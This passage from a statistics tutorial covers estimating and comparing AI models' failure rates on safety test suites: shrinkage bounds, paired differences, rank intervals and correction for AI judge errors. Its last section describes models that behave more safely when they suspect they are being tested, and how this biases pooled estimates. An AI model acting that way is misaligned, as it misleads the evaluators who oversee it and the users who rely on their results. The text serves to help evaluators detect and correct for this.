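| Model | Failures in 200 | Direct upper bound | Shrunken upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| 7 | 23 | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 25 | 16.9% | 14.7% |
| 9 | 28 | 18.5% | 15.6% |
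| 10 | 31 | 20.2% | 16.6% |

Models 7 and 8 pass only because the evaluator pooled them with other models, most of which did better. That is hard to defend for a safety limit. If a model's true rate were 18.2%, the shrunken bound would reach that rate only about half the time, even with the mean and A known, so the direct bound is the better basis for release decisions.

However, this rule also rejects some safe models. A model passes if it fails at most 21 of 200 prompts, and a model with a true failure rate of 10% passes only about 65% of the time. A developer who is confident in its model should ask for more prompts.

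### Differences between two models

To compare two models, the evaluator needs the variance of the difference between their errors:

variance of error 1 + variance of error 2 − 2 × covariance of the errors

Overlap between the two separate intervals is a poor substitute, because it ignores the covariance.

Shrunken rates share errors in the pooled mean and in A. Error in the mean moves every estimate in the same direction, so with equal test counts it cancels from the difference. Error in A cancels only partly for two models on the same side of the mean, and it adds up for two on opposite sides. Too much shrinkage, for example, makes the worst model look too safe and the safest model look too dangerous. With a flat prior on A, the variance of the difference is

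2D(1 − B̂) + (variance of B) × (y_i − y_j)²

The estimated difference is 1.1 ± 5.0 points between Models 10 and 9, and 7.4 ± 5.9 points between Models 10 and 1. Adding the two models' separate variances would give ± 5.5 in both cases, which is too wide for the first difference and too narrow for the second.

Software can supply part of the covariance. In lme4, vcov with full = TRUE gives the joint covariance of the fixed and random effects, again treating the variance components as known. In glmmTMB, the option cov.fit = TRUE gives the covariance of the predictions.

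Shared prompts usually matter more. Model 10 failed 31 prompts and Model 6 failed 21, a difference of 5 points. If their results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 3.4 points. But suppose 15 of the failed prompts were the same for both models, so that 16 were failed only by Model 10 and 6 only by Model 6. The paired standard error is then 2.3 points, and the same 5-point difference is 2.2 standard errors instead of 1.5.

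The same overlap also affects shrinkage. If the sampling errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, only half of the sampling variance contributes to the differences among models. The estimate of A then rises from 7.4 to 9.7, and Model 10's rate rises from 13.4% to 14.5%. An evaluator who has the result for every prompt can estimate this correlation, and she should publish those results unless identifying the prompts would be too dangerous.

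### Ranks

Ranking models by shrunken rates gives the same order as ranking them by direct rates when every model has the same number of tests, but it can favor a barely tested model when the numbers differ.

Shrunken rates are also less spread out than the true rates, so they give a misleading count of how many models exceed a limit. None of the ten shrunken rates is above 15%, but if each model's error is normally distributed with the Prasad–Rao variance, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one true rate is above 15%.

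In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (July 2026) showed how to compute intervals for models' ranks. They test each pair of models in both directions and correct for the number of tests. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

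If errors are independent, this method finds Model 10's direct rate significantly worse than those of only three of the other nine models, Models 1, 2 and 3. Model 10 could therefore rank anywhere from worst to seventh worst. Model 5 could rank anywhere from first to tenth. Paired results would probably narrow these ranges.

The ranges also depend on what the evaluator treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed 15 language models' answers to exam questions in 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, they could distinguish the models clearly. Treating the wordings as the sample gave a similar result, even with only 57 wordings. But when they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger population, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. In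 virology, the models were almost indistinguishable.

For safety suites, hazard categories could replace subjects. A ranking that seems certain for one suite's prompts may then be quite uncertain for new kinds of hazard.

Most of the paper's intervals have 95% coverage for each model separately. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that this coverage isn't enough when a reader picks a model after seeing the ranks, and they also give wider intervals that cover all the true ranks at once. A report that highlights the safest or most dangerous model needs the wider intervals.

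They also suggest an indifference margin, a difference too small to matter in practice. In their data, a two-point margin made the rank intervals overlap even when every answer counted as an observation. With that margin, Model 10 would be significantly worse than only Model 1. The evaluator should set the margin in advance or choose it using a separate part of the data.

### Wrong grades and suspicious models

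No interval so far allows for a grader's mistakes. Suppose an AI judge catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. The rate it reports is then

0.80 × true rate + 0.03 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate changes Model 10's 15.5% to 16.2% and Model 1's 5.0% to 2.6%. The judge's errors made the models look more alike than they are. The correction also raises the sampling variance from 4.5 to 7.6, even without counting uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the judge flags only 1% of safe answers, Model 1's corrected rate is 5.1%, about twice the 2.6% above. Grading more prompts with the same judge wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about how often it flags safe answers.

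*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using a small set of answers graded by humans and a much larger set graded only by the judge. The method uses the human grades to limit the range of the estimated error rates, which adds some bias but reduces noise. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that allows the judge's accuracy to vary with its confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

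The human-graded sample has to contain enough failures. At a failure rate of 10%, 200 graded answers include about 20 unsafe ones, so an estimate that the judge catches 80% of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The evaluator should correct each direct rate and its variance before shrinking. She should also check the judge separately on each model's answers, since Shen and colleagues assume that both sets of answers come from the same model.

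An observed failure rate is harder to correct when the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. If a model recognizes half of the prompts as tests and never fails on those, an observed failure rate of 5% means a rate of 10% on the rest.

Pooling can spread the error to other models. If most models in the pool recognize the suite as a test, the pooled mean is too low, and shrinkage lowers the estimated rate for a model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. The evaluator can report failure rates separately for runs in which the model mentioned being tested, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Comparing the test results with records of failures in ordinary use is a stronger check, if the developer will share them.
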